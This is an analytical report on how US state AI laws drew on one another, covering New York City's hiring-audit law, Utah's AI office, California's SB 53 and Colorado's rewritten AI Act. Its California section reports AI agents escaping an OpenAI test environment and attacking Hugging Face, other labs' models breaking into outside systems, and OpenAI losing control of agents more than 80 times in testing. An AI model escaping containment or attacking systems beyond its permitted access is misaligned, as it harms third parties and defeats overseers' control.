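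The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains part of the gap. The department had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post their audits. Job applicants, who might have complained, often didn't know that software was screening them. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

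The study and the audit are good evidence that a disclosure law produces little information if employers decide whether it covers them and the agency waits for complaints. Neither measured whether hiring became fairer. They also can't show whether bias audits would work under a stricter agency, because the city never tried stricter enforcement.

Legislators elsewhere knew of the law, since MultiState describes it as a template for many state bills, but it is much less clear that they used its results. The study came out early enough to inform Colorado's first vote, since *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, first posted in January 2024, cites it, though a later revision may have added the reference. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino offered lessons on data quality and metrics to help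 other cities and states write similar laws. They work for a firm that built software for these audits, so they had practical knowledge of the law but also a commercial reason to want more like it.

RiskTemplate writes that other states are watching the city closely, but that doesn't show that they changed their bills in response. It is unclear whether any later bill cites the study or the audit. A sponsor who had taken the findings seriously would probably have given employers less say over whether the law covered them, or let the agency inspect companies that publish nothing. The bills based on Workday's draft would have let employers keep that say through their "controlling factor" test.

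### Utah's laboratory

Utah set up an office to gather evidence before writing its chatbot law. A 2024 act created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", where a company can test a product under an agreement that relaxes some rules for it. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Work*, the office is supposed to report to a legislative committee each year before November 30 on what it found and which laws it recommends.

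The Utah Office of AI Policy chose AI in mental health care as its first subject. Its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) lists a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour, panels and focus groups, and says staff were already working on legislative language. Legislators introduced HB 452 on February 10, 2025, and it became law on March 25, according to *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), an entry in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, restricts advertising and the sharing of users' data, and gives suppliers a legal defence if they follow a detailed written policy.

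So the office led to the law. Utah Policy's *Utah Paves the Way in AI Governance* says the office's recommendations "directly informed and became" HB 452, which passed unanimously. This source is a promotional release, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* also links the bill to the office's early work on mental health.

HB 452 had better preparation than most AI bills get, but the evidence behind it is weaker than one would expect from a "laboratory". Around the time the office opened, Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* reported that a draft bill would probably circulate by the end of the year. Officials therefore expected to legislate before they had collected most of their evidence. A survey of therapists can show what worries them and which rules they would accept, but not whether patients are safer when a chatbot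 discloses that it is software. Utah was also studying its own problem, so the bill isn't a case of learning from another government.

Utah also revised a rule already in force. Its 2024 act required some disclosure of AI, and in 2025 SB 226 limited the duty to disclose up front to "high risk" interactions such as medical or financial advice. The sponsor, Senator Kirk Cullimore, said the earlier law had, in hindsight, been too broad, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). He may have based that judgment on the rule's effects, or only on complaints from companies.

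Nevada took a different approach in 2025 and banned AI systems from providing mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board summarized the Nevada and Utah laws alongside the text of a bill. Under Brandeis's laboratory argument, states should make comparisons like this one, but both laws were new, and the board's summary covers only duties and penalties.

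### California's first year

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, treats it largely as a way of producing evidence. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates AI early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the state gets some means of checking. Lawmakers can then use what the state finds out when they write later laws.

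This is a sensible reason to pass a disclosure law before anyone knows which precautions work. But Singer and colleagues also say that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, so other states copied the experiment before it had produced many results. Some of the report's writers know the subject well but aren't detached from it, because they have since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates, or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

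The frameworks are the law's most visible product. Anthropic published one for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. But companies had been publishing such documents voluntarily since September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counts twelve that have done so. A legislator in another state therefore couldn't credit SB 53 with the existence of frameworks.

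California's law may have made companies' frameworks more detailed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, can't tell how much of the improvement was due to California rather than Europe.

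Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. SB 53 requires them to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified what had changed. The main measure is

$$\text{silent revision rate}=\frac{\text{silent changes}+\text{partly announced changes}}{\text{all material changes}}$$

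Companies failed to fully announce 64% of the traced changes. They didn't mention 30% at all, and for the other 34% they mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to fully announce 70% of these, against 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu concludes that the law requires the wrong document, because a justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed.

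An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu didn't compare revisions before and after SB 53, so the figures don't measure the law's effect. They do show a gap that another state could close by requiring a full list of changes. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its main safety policy. For the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, it publishes a list of changes but has withdrawn three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list.

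California's separate law on training data had a similar start. The first disclosures under it by OpenAI and Anthropic gave only general descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

SB 53's reporting rule had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems. At an August 10 hearing (transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026), Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services gave no number, but said that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" and that the state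 knew of the incidents because companies had chosen to disclose them.

Mission Local explains that the reporting duty covers a short list of incidents outside evaluations, such as physical injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told the newspaper that lawmakers hadn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. That is a fair point about the law's purpose, but a law meant to gather evidence about frontier AI still didn't require a report of what was probably the most informative incident of its first year.

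The portal is confidential, and the office's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. Even then, the number of reports would be hard to interpret, because zero reports could mean either that there were no qualifying incidents or that companies didn't report them. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Wright and colleagues had much the same problem with employers in New York.

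Enforcement has produced little evidence about SB 53 either. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, which this one could not, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute shows that a law is hard to enforce when it holds companies to rules they wrote themselves.

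California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition law and its public-nuisance statute in the caption. The opening allegations don't mention SB 53, but it could still come into the case because the state can use the unfair-competition law to sue over violations of other laws. One allegation, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, resembles a failure to follow a published framework.

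The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Johnson (2026) summarizes this accusation as stonewalling in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. If the complaint is right, the state learned of those cases from an investigation rather than from its new reporting system.

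These failures led to proposals for change. In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a state agency and a panel of experts. They include wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

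The incident-reporting proposal is a good example of a government learning from its own law. The fault appeared first, officials discussed it in public, and the proposed change addresses it. The shutdown power has a longer history. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to be able to shut down their models. The attacks made such a power easier to justify, but they aren't evidence that it would work.

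Illinois could not have learned from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, because its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, about two weeks earlier. The best evidence about California's reporting rule therefore came after three states had adopted versions of it.

### Learning without results

Lawmakers who had no results from other AI laws could still use other evidence, such as expert reports. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 sought to carry out the recommendations of an expert group that reported in June 2025. Acting on such a report counts as learning if the experts describe how similar rules have worked elsewhere and the legislature acts for that reason. If the experts only judge what ought to work, the legislature has taken good advice but has no more evidence about the rule's effects than they had.

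Legislators could also learn from results in other fields of law, though how much depends on how similar the problems are. The impact ratio in Local Law 144 comes from decades of practice in job-discrimination cases. For incident reporting, legislators could look at aviation, where safety agencies collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. An AI law that requires reports only after serious harm loses most of the benefit of collecting near misses. But airlines fly much the same aircraft for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months, so a lesson from one AI incident may not stay useful as long.

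Incidents are strong evidence of a problem but usually poor evidence of whether a particular remedy works. The attack on Hugging Face should raise a legislator's estimate of the danger from AI agents, but it should barely change her view of whether mandatory audits prevent such attacks. OpenAI wasn't under an audit requirement in California, so the attack could have happened whether or not audits work. An incident tests a rule only where the rule applies. This one did test California's reporting threshold, which missed the attack, and another state that changed its own threshold for that reason would be learning in the full sense.

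Hearings can bring any of this evidence to legislators, but their value depends on who testifies. The first two panels on August 10 included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the security company Palo Alto Networks, along with Snow. Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, who chaired the hearing, said that legislators keep up with the subject through regular briefings from the AI companies and a committee of the National Conference of State Legislatures. The companies know things that nobody else does, such as how the attacks happened, but they also have an interest in how the state responds. Anthropic's witness suggested changing which models SB 53 covers.

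An estimate of compliance costs made before any similar law takes effect is a forecast. Using one may be prudent, but it isn't learning from a policy's effects. Measured costs from a law already in force would count, but they wouldn't be enough to show whether the law works, since costs can be low because companies are ignoring it.

Political lessons came much faster than any of these, beginning with Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 a year later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state frontier bills through June 2026, calls the states laboratories of democracy because they tried different approaches. It finds that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Legislators elsewhere could see those outcomes within weeks of a vote.

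## Why did Colorado delay its AI Act and then replace it?

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed both the original law and its replacement, and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both. No other state had such a law for Colorado to learn from, and by 2026 the state was under pressure from companies, a federal lawsuit and the White House to retreat. This makes the reversal harder to read as a sign of learning from other states, which Adam suggests such a reversal can be.

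### A bill from a network of legislators

The 2024 law, SB 24-205, grew out of the multistate working group led by Connecticut senator James Maroney and convened by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank. Maroney first described his plan for the group in May 2023, and it started with more than 60 members, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. *FPF Clarifies Non-Partisan State Work* (Polonetsky, 2025) lists Rodriguez as a member of the group's steering committee.

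Maroney wrote Connecticut's SB 2 with the group's help. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that its members wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. Colorado's bill also originated in the group, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*.

The Colorado and Connecticut bills moved through their legislatures at almost the same time. Colorado legislators introduced their bill on April 10, 2024, and a Senate committee approved it on April 24. The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 the same day, Rice reported in *Setting the Stage* for FPF. Both bills were to take effect on February 1, 2026. Connecticut's House never voted on SB 2 because Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive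 AI Bills for 2025* (2024). Colorado's legislature passed its bill on May 8, four weeks after its introduction.

Maroney's work probably influenced Colorado's law a good deal, but an event-history model would detect no influence from Connecticut because Connecticut hadn't adopted anything. Both bills may have drawn on the group's discussions and drafts, or Colorado's drafters may have worked directly from Connecticut's text.

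The Future of Privacy Forum presents the group as a place to learn. Its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes the forum as a "neutral facilitator" and says the lawmakers chose the topics themselves. The group's steering committee included Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas. The stated aim was a shared understanding of new technologies, a reasonable goal for part-time legislators with few staff.

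The group could also supply legislators with text. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, Rodriguez and other members said they planned to release "draft models of legislation" for 2025, and that a model from some members wouldn't imply endorsement by the rest. Companies such as Workday also had access to the group. The Future of Privacy Forum, which hosted the group, says in a report posted on the Colorado legislature's website that it also engaged directly with state policymakers on numerous proposals.

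A legislator could easily have used the group in both ways, by hearing from experts and then taking home a draft. In early 2024 the group's members had few results from such laws to study, but they could learn about the risks of AI, drafting and one another's politics. FPF stopped coordinating the group in February 2025, when opponents of state AI laws were criticizing its role. Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025) reports that by April Maroney was calling the group "on pause".

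### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about someone or were a substantial factor in it. Consequential decisions were those about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

The act's central duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it followed a list of steps, unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

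Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and review it every year. They also had to tell people about the system, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Developers had to give deployers the information needed for the impact assessments. Both had to publish summaries of their high-risk systems and report discrimination problems to the attorney general within 90 days.

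An employer that used software to rank job applicants would therefore have had to check for bias even if no one had complained. Critics thought this was too much to ask of ordinary businesses. Consumer Reports (2025) defended the law, pointing out that it exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the risk assessments and required developers to give deployers what they needed to comply.

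### Two years of delay

Governor Polis expected the law to change when he signed it. He signed the bill "with reservations" on May 17, 2024, after the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had urged him to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He objected to its "complex compliance regime", as Davis Wright Tremaine recounts, and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. Earlier that month he had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because the long wait before it took effect left time to improve it, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported.

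A week later, trade associations wrote to Gov. Jared Polis that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). In December, BSA (2024), a software industry group, proposed line-by-line edits to the law. One edit would have limited the law to decisions by a deployer that affected someone's eligibility for a service and led the deployer to provide or deny it.

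Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 session. Polis then called a special session, partly to take up the AI law, but legislators still couldn't agree on a rewrite and only postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. That year Polis also supported a Republican proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed the proposal, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that had wanted Colorado to keep the stronger law.

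Colorado has had several task forces on the law, according to legislative staff (Vivek 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*). The one that succeeded started work in late 2025. Governor Jared Polis convened it, and its members included technology companies, business groups, labour organizations and progressive groups (Klamann, *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*, The Denver Post).

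Federal pressure was also growing. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws named Colorado's as an example of "excessive State regulation". *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) describes the order as part of the background to the rewrite. Although an executive order can't repeal a state law, it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court.

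In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law. It argued that parts of the law violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. EPIC says the challenge particularly targeted the law's requirements on algorithmic discrimination.

Attorney General Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and the judge agreed on April 27, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The order stops Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

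Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced that replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The final votes on the 2024 law were 28 to 7 and 41 to 22. Rodriguez called the new act a bill "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with". Polis signed it on May 14.

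### What changed

SB 26-189 removed most of the 2024 law's duties to prevent harm and rewrote people's rights when a decision goes against them. The 2024 law already included rights to notice, correction and human review, although several law firms describe these as new. The table compares the main provisions.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a decision | Software using personal data whose output is more than a minor factor and affects the decision |
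| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; liability under existing discrimination laws, divided by fault |
| Prevention | Risk programme, impact assessment and annual review | None |
| Reporting | Public summaries; reports to the attorney general | None, but companies must keep records for three years |
| Notice of use | Yes | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
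| Explanation of a bad outcome | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of data | Yes | Yes, except opinions, predictions and scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person with power to change the decision |
| Banks | Exempt if examiners already applied similar rules | Covered, though federal credit notices can satisfy the notice duties |
| Protection for companies | Defence for those that follow a recognized risk framework and correct violations | 60 days to correct most violations, until 2030 |
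| Contracts between developers and deployers | No special rule | No shifting of liability for a company's own discrimination |

The new act's duties are lighter, but it covers more in some respects. Marmor and colleagues note that the old law covered only systems that "infer" how to produce an output, while the new one can cover a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an accepted range. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the new test for a tool's influence is probably easier to meet than the old "substantial factor" test. But the new act leaves out legal services and exempts most health-care providers from its main duties, except when they make employment decisions.

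The change to human review could matter a lot. An employer can nearly always have a person look at a rejected application, so review is technically feasible. But an employer that rejects 50,000 applicants a year could argue that reviewing them all isn't commercially reasonable. The new law is more specific about the review itself, though. The reviewer has to consider the underlying evidence and can't just default to the software's answer.

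The loss of the impact assessment is more serious, because discrimination often can't be seen in a single decision. Suppose a tool recommends 20 of every 100 men for interview and 10 of every 100 women. A rejected woman may receive a truthful explanation that a gap in her employment lowered her score. She can correct the dates if they're wrong and ask somebody to review the decision. But she wouldn't learn from the explanation that the tool recommends women at half the rate of men. A good impact assessment would have tested for that difference.

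EPIC criticizes the new law for removing these safety and testing requirements and for exempting many of the industries likely to use such tools. Goodwin, a law firm that advises companies, thinks businesses may keep testing anyway. They can still lose a discrimination case, and they can no longer use a contract to pass the cost of their own discrimination to someone else. This incentive to test depends on applicants or officials finding enough evidence to bring a case.

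The state also expects to spend very little on enforcement. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that this may be too little to find companies that disclose nothing.

### Did the new term come from California?

The new law replaces the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which California also uses in regulations under its consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two sets of rules in *A view from DC*. Both start to apply on January 1, 2027.

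Both definitions begin by describing technology that processes personal information ("data" in Colorado's) and uses computation. But California's rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's include technology that helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision.

An employer could be exempt in California but covered in Colorado for the same hiring process. Suppose software scores job applicants, and a trained recruiter reads each application and its score before deciding. California's rules don't cover the tool if the recruiter understands the score, weighs it with the other information and has the authority to reject it. Colorado's law covers the tool if the score plays more than a trivial part in the decision and affects the outcome.

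California also requires businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or to offer an appeal to a human, with some exceptions. This Colorado law has no opt-out, but it gives people a right to correct data, a right that California's regulations on these tools don't mention.

Colorado's drafters probably took the term from California, either directly or through somebody who knew its rules. The phrase "uses computation" is unusual enough to suggest contact. Colorado's own privacy law already regulated similar decisions under the name "profiling", so the drafters could have used that term instead. The two states were also connected through Maureen Mahoney of the California Privacy Protection Agency, who had served with Rodriguez on the multistate group's steering committee. This evidence doesn't prove that California was the source, because both states could have used another text.

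Colorado set a different threshold from California's and gave people different rights, so it didn't copy California's policy as a whole. It couldn't have learned from the results of California's rules either, because those rules hadn't started to apply.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a federal law on the information that companies use to judge people, may have influenced the new law more. Goodwin sees a resemblance between the two. SB 26-189 names the 1970 act and lets lenders use the notices they already send under federal credit law. Legislators could have looked at decades of experience with these notices, including whether people who receive them correct mistakes. It is unclear whether anyone on the task force did.

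### From statute to rules

The act leaves some of its hardest questions to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law invited comments until July 13. It asked whether empirical research supported particular rules, what compliance would cost, and which other laws the department could draw on. One of its stated principles was to harmonize the rules with those of other states and countries.

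The Colorado Department of Law published a first draft of its rules on August 11. According to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the draft set out what a company must tell someone after a decision goes against them and when human review counts as "meaningful". It also covered a separate chatbot law from the same legislative session. The department revised the draft after comments and issued an interim version on October 6.

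Under the interim version, the department would presume that a tool's output had materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker had looked at it, and the decision was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information.

Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion for her own reasons would still trigger it. That is true, but only the employer knows how she reached her conclusion, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence. The presumption would also leave employers less freedom to exempt themselves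 than New York City's hiring law does, though it is unclear whether the department had that law in mind.

The Chamber also opposed a requirement to name each source of personal data and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Other business groups also wanted more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing on October 26.

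As of early December 2026, no final rules had been reported. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. Because the April order also covers the replacement law, companies may have to comply with it from January 1 while the attorney general still can't enforce it.

Once enforcement starts, the attorney general must report to the legislature each January on the cases filed and the chances given to correct violations. The first report is due in 2028, but the requirement expires on January 1, 2030, so there will be only two reports. Other states could learn from them how often Colorado used the law, but not whether decisions became fairer.

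### Learning, lobbying or federal pressure?

One explanation for the rewrite is that legislators learned what the law would cost before it did any damage. The sponsors did talk about costs. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Senate President James Coleman called the new bill "reasonable for businesses to comply with". Companies preparing for the June 2026 start could have given the task force real evidence about costs by reporting what they had spent.

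But Polis called the law too complex on the day he signed it, before anyone had tried to comply. His objection was a prediction, and it may have been a good one. Nobody could measure how much discrimination the law prevented, so legislators could at most have known its costs. Figures seem to have been scarce as late as October 2026, when the Chamber complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what the new rules would cost.

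The evidence of political learning is much better. Rodriguez said at the signing that his first law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead" of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). After the failures of 2025, he brought more of the interested groups into the negotiations. He had learned what could pass and survive in Colorado, but that isn't evidence of whether impact assessments work.

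Lobbying explains more of what changed. Industry groups opposed the bill before Polis signed it, wrote to him a week later and kept proposing edits. The legislature then removed the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Marmor and colleagues, writing for business clients, call these the old law's most burdensome obligations.

The task force supplied much of the replacement's wording. The framework from the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) defines "covered ADMT" in the same words as the statute and has a nearly identical exception for general-purpose chatbots. Klamann reports that members pleaded with legislators to leave the main points of their agreement alone, and that the legislature largely did. Labour and progressive groups helped negotiate the text within the state, so it wasn't a company's model bill like Workday's.

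Businesses didn't get everything they wanted either. BSA had asked for a narrower definition of a consequential decision, but the new one is probably broader. Banks lost an exemption, and technology companies can't make their customers pay for discrimination that is the companies' own fault. Lobbying weakened the law, but companies seem to have accepted wider coverage in exchange for much lighter duties.

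Federal pressure came too late to explain why Colorado wanted to revise the law. Polis had asked for changes 19 months before Trump's order, when Joe Biden was still president, and the failed amendments and the postponement also preceded it. Goodwin lists federal efforts against state AI laws among the concerns that led to the rewrite, along with a May 2026 agreement in the EU to delay parts of its AI Act. The EU agreement can't have prompted a task force that had been working since late 2025. The executive order might have, if it came before the task force was formed, but Klamann's account doesn't make clear whether it did.

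Pressure from Washington may still explain why negotiators succeeded in 2026 after failing in 2025. Each side had more reason to settle than it had the year before. Consumer groups now had to worry that a court would block the whole law, and businesses faced the original law on June 30 if the talks failed and the court didn't protect them. The four days between the judge's order and the bill's introduction are weak evidence that the order prompted the bill. The session was about to end and the old law would start within weeks, so legislators would have needed a bill in early May even without the lawsuit.

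The suit may have had more influence on the discrimination duty, its main target. Removing that duty also weakened the case for the risk programmes and assessments, which were partly a way for a company to show that it had taken reasonable care. But businesses had been attacking the law for two years, so lobbying could explain the removal just as well. The task force's drafts could help to distinguish the lawsuit's influence from that of lobbying. If its members had already given up the discrimination duty before April 2026, xAI's lawsuit can't have been the reason, although the executive order still could have been.

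## What did other states take from Colorado?

About two dozen bills on algorithmic discrimination came out of the multistate group behind Colorado's 2024 law. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) calls mandatory impact assessments a key feature of these bills. No other state enacted one with its main duties intact.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that other states learned from Colorado's troubles. The sponsor in Texas gave up on his first bill in March 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill ten days later, and Connecticut's sponsor removed the core of his in May. Colorado didn't postpone its law until later that year, and didn't repeal it until 2026.

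It is also unclear how much of the text originally came from Colorado. The free-market R Street Institute told Connecticut legislators in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2* that their 2025 bill was modelled on Colorado's law. But Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* describes a 2024 Connecticut bill as a model for Colorado.

### Virginia

Virginia came closest to following Colorado. Its legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025, by 21 votes to 19 in the Senate and 51 to 47 in the House. Andrews explains in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that companies using high-risk AI would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and adopt a risk-management policy. The bill also required impact assessments.

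Virginia's legislators changed Colorado's policy. They left out its public disclosures and its coverage of decisions about government services such as Medicaid. Colorado's law listed two kinds of routine task that didn't count as high-risk, and Virginia's bill listed four, according to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*. The bill also excluded 19 types of software, from video games to antivirus programs. EPIC complained that companies could simply decide the bill didn't cover them.

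These changes look more like the result of bargaining than a response to evidence. The sponsor, Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, said she had spent more than a year working with interested groups, and that each had won something and given something up. Verizon and a broadband association supported the amended version.

Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24. In his veto message (Virginia Governor's Office, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he said it would cost the state jobs, investment and new technology. He thought its framework was too rigid for a fast-moving industry and especially hard on small firms without large legal departments. He also said existing laws dealt with discrimination and privacy.

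Legislators could have checked Youngkin's claim about existing laws by reading those laws. His other claims were predictions, and he gave no cost estimate and didn't mention Colorado or any other state. He cited 10,000 new startups, but that figure only shows that Virginia's economy was doing well without the bill.

The Chamber of Progress, a coalition backed by technology companies that opposed the bill, had forecast that compliance could cost Virginia's AI businesses $290 million, according to CIO Dive. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) gives the forecast as nearly $30 million. Nobody could have checked either figure against actual costs, because no state had such a law in force.

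Youngkin's veto message relies on a prediction, so it isn't evidence that he learned from another state. The prediction may have been correct, and a governor can reasonably veto a bill on that basis. CSIS attributes the veto to Republican politics and the Trump administration's opposition to regulation.

### Texas

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, belonged to the multistate group. In 2024 he said he wanted to write a "red state model" that other states could use, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025). His first bill resembled Colorado's law, but the one that passed had little in common with it.

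| Date | Stage | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | HB 1709 proposed | Duty of reasonable care, annual impact assessments and consumer notices for high-risk systems |
| 14 March 2025 | New bill, HB 149 | Drops the high-risk category, duty of care and impact assessments; applies AI notices and the bans on social scoring and biometric identification only to government; removes the AI council's power to make rules |
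| May 2025 | Senate committee amendments | Changes the definition of AI; exempts some biometric data used to develop AI; treats banks that follow banking law as complying with the discrimination rule |
| 22 June 2025 | HB 149 signed | Requires AI notices from state agencies and health-care providers; bans intentional discrimination, with exemptions for insurers and financial institutions |

The biggest change to the remaining private-sector rules was the new test for discrimination. Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. Under HB 1709, the landlord would have had to take reasonable care to keep the software from discriminating unlawfully. Under the final act, the difference in rejection rates is "not sufficient by itself" to show that anyone intended to discriminate, so a landlord who never checks the rates is fairly safe.

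Almost all the cuts came at once, less than three months after Capriglione proposed the first bill. TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) reports that technology companies and free-market groups had pushed back aggressively. The House then passed the new version 146 to 3.

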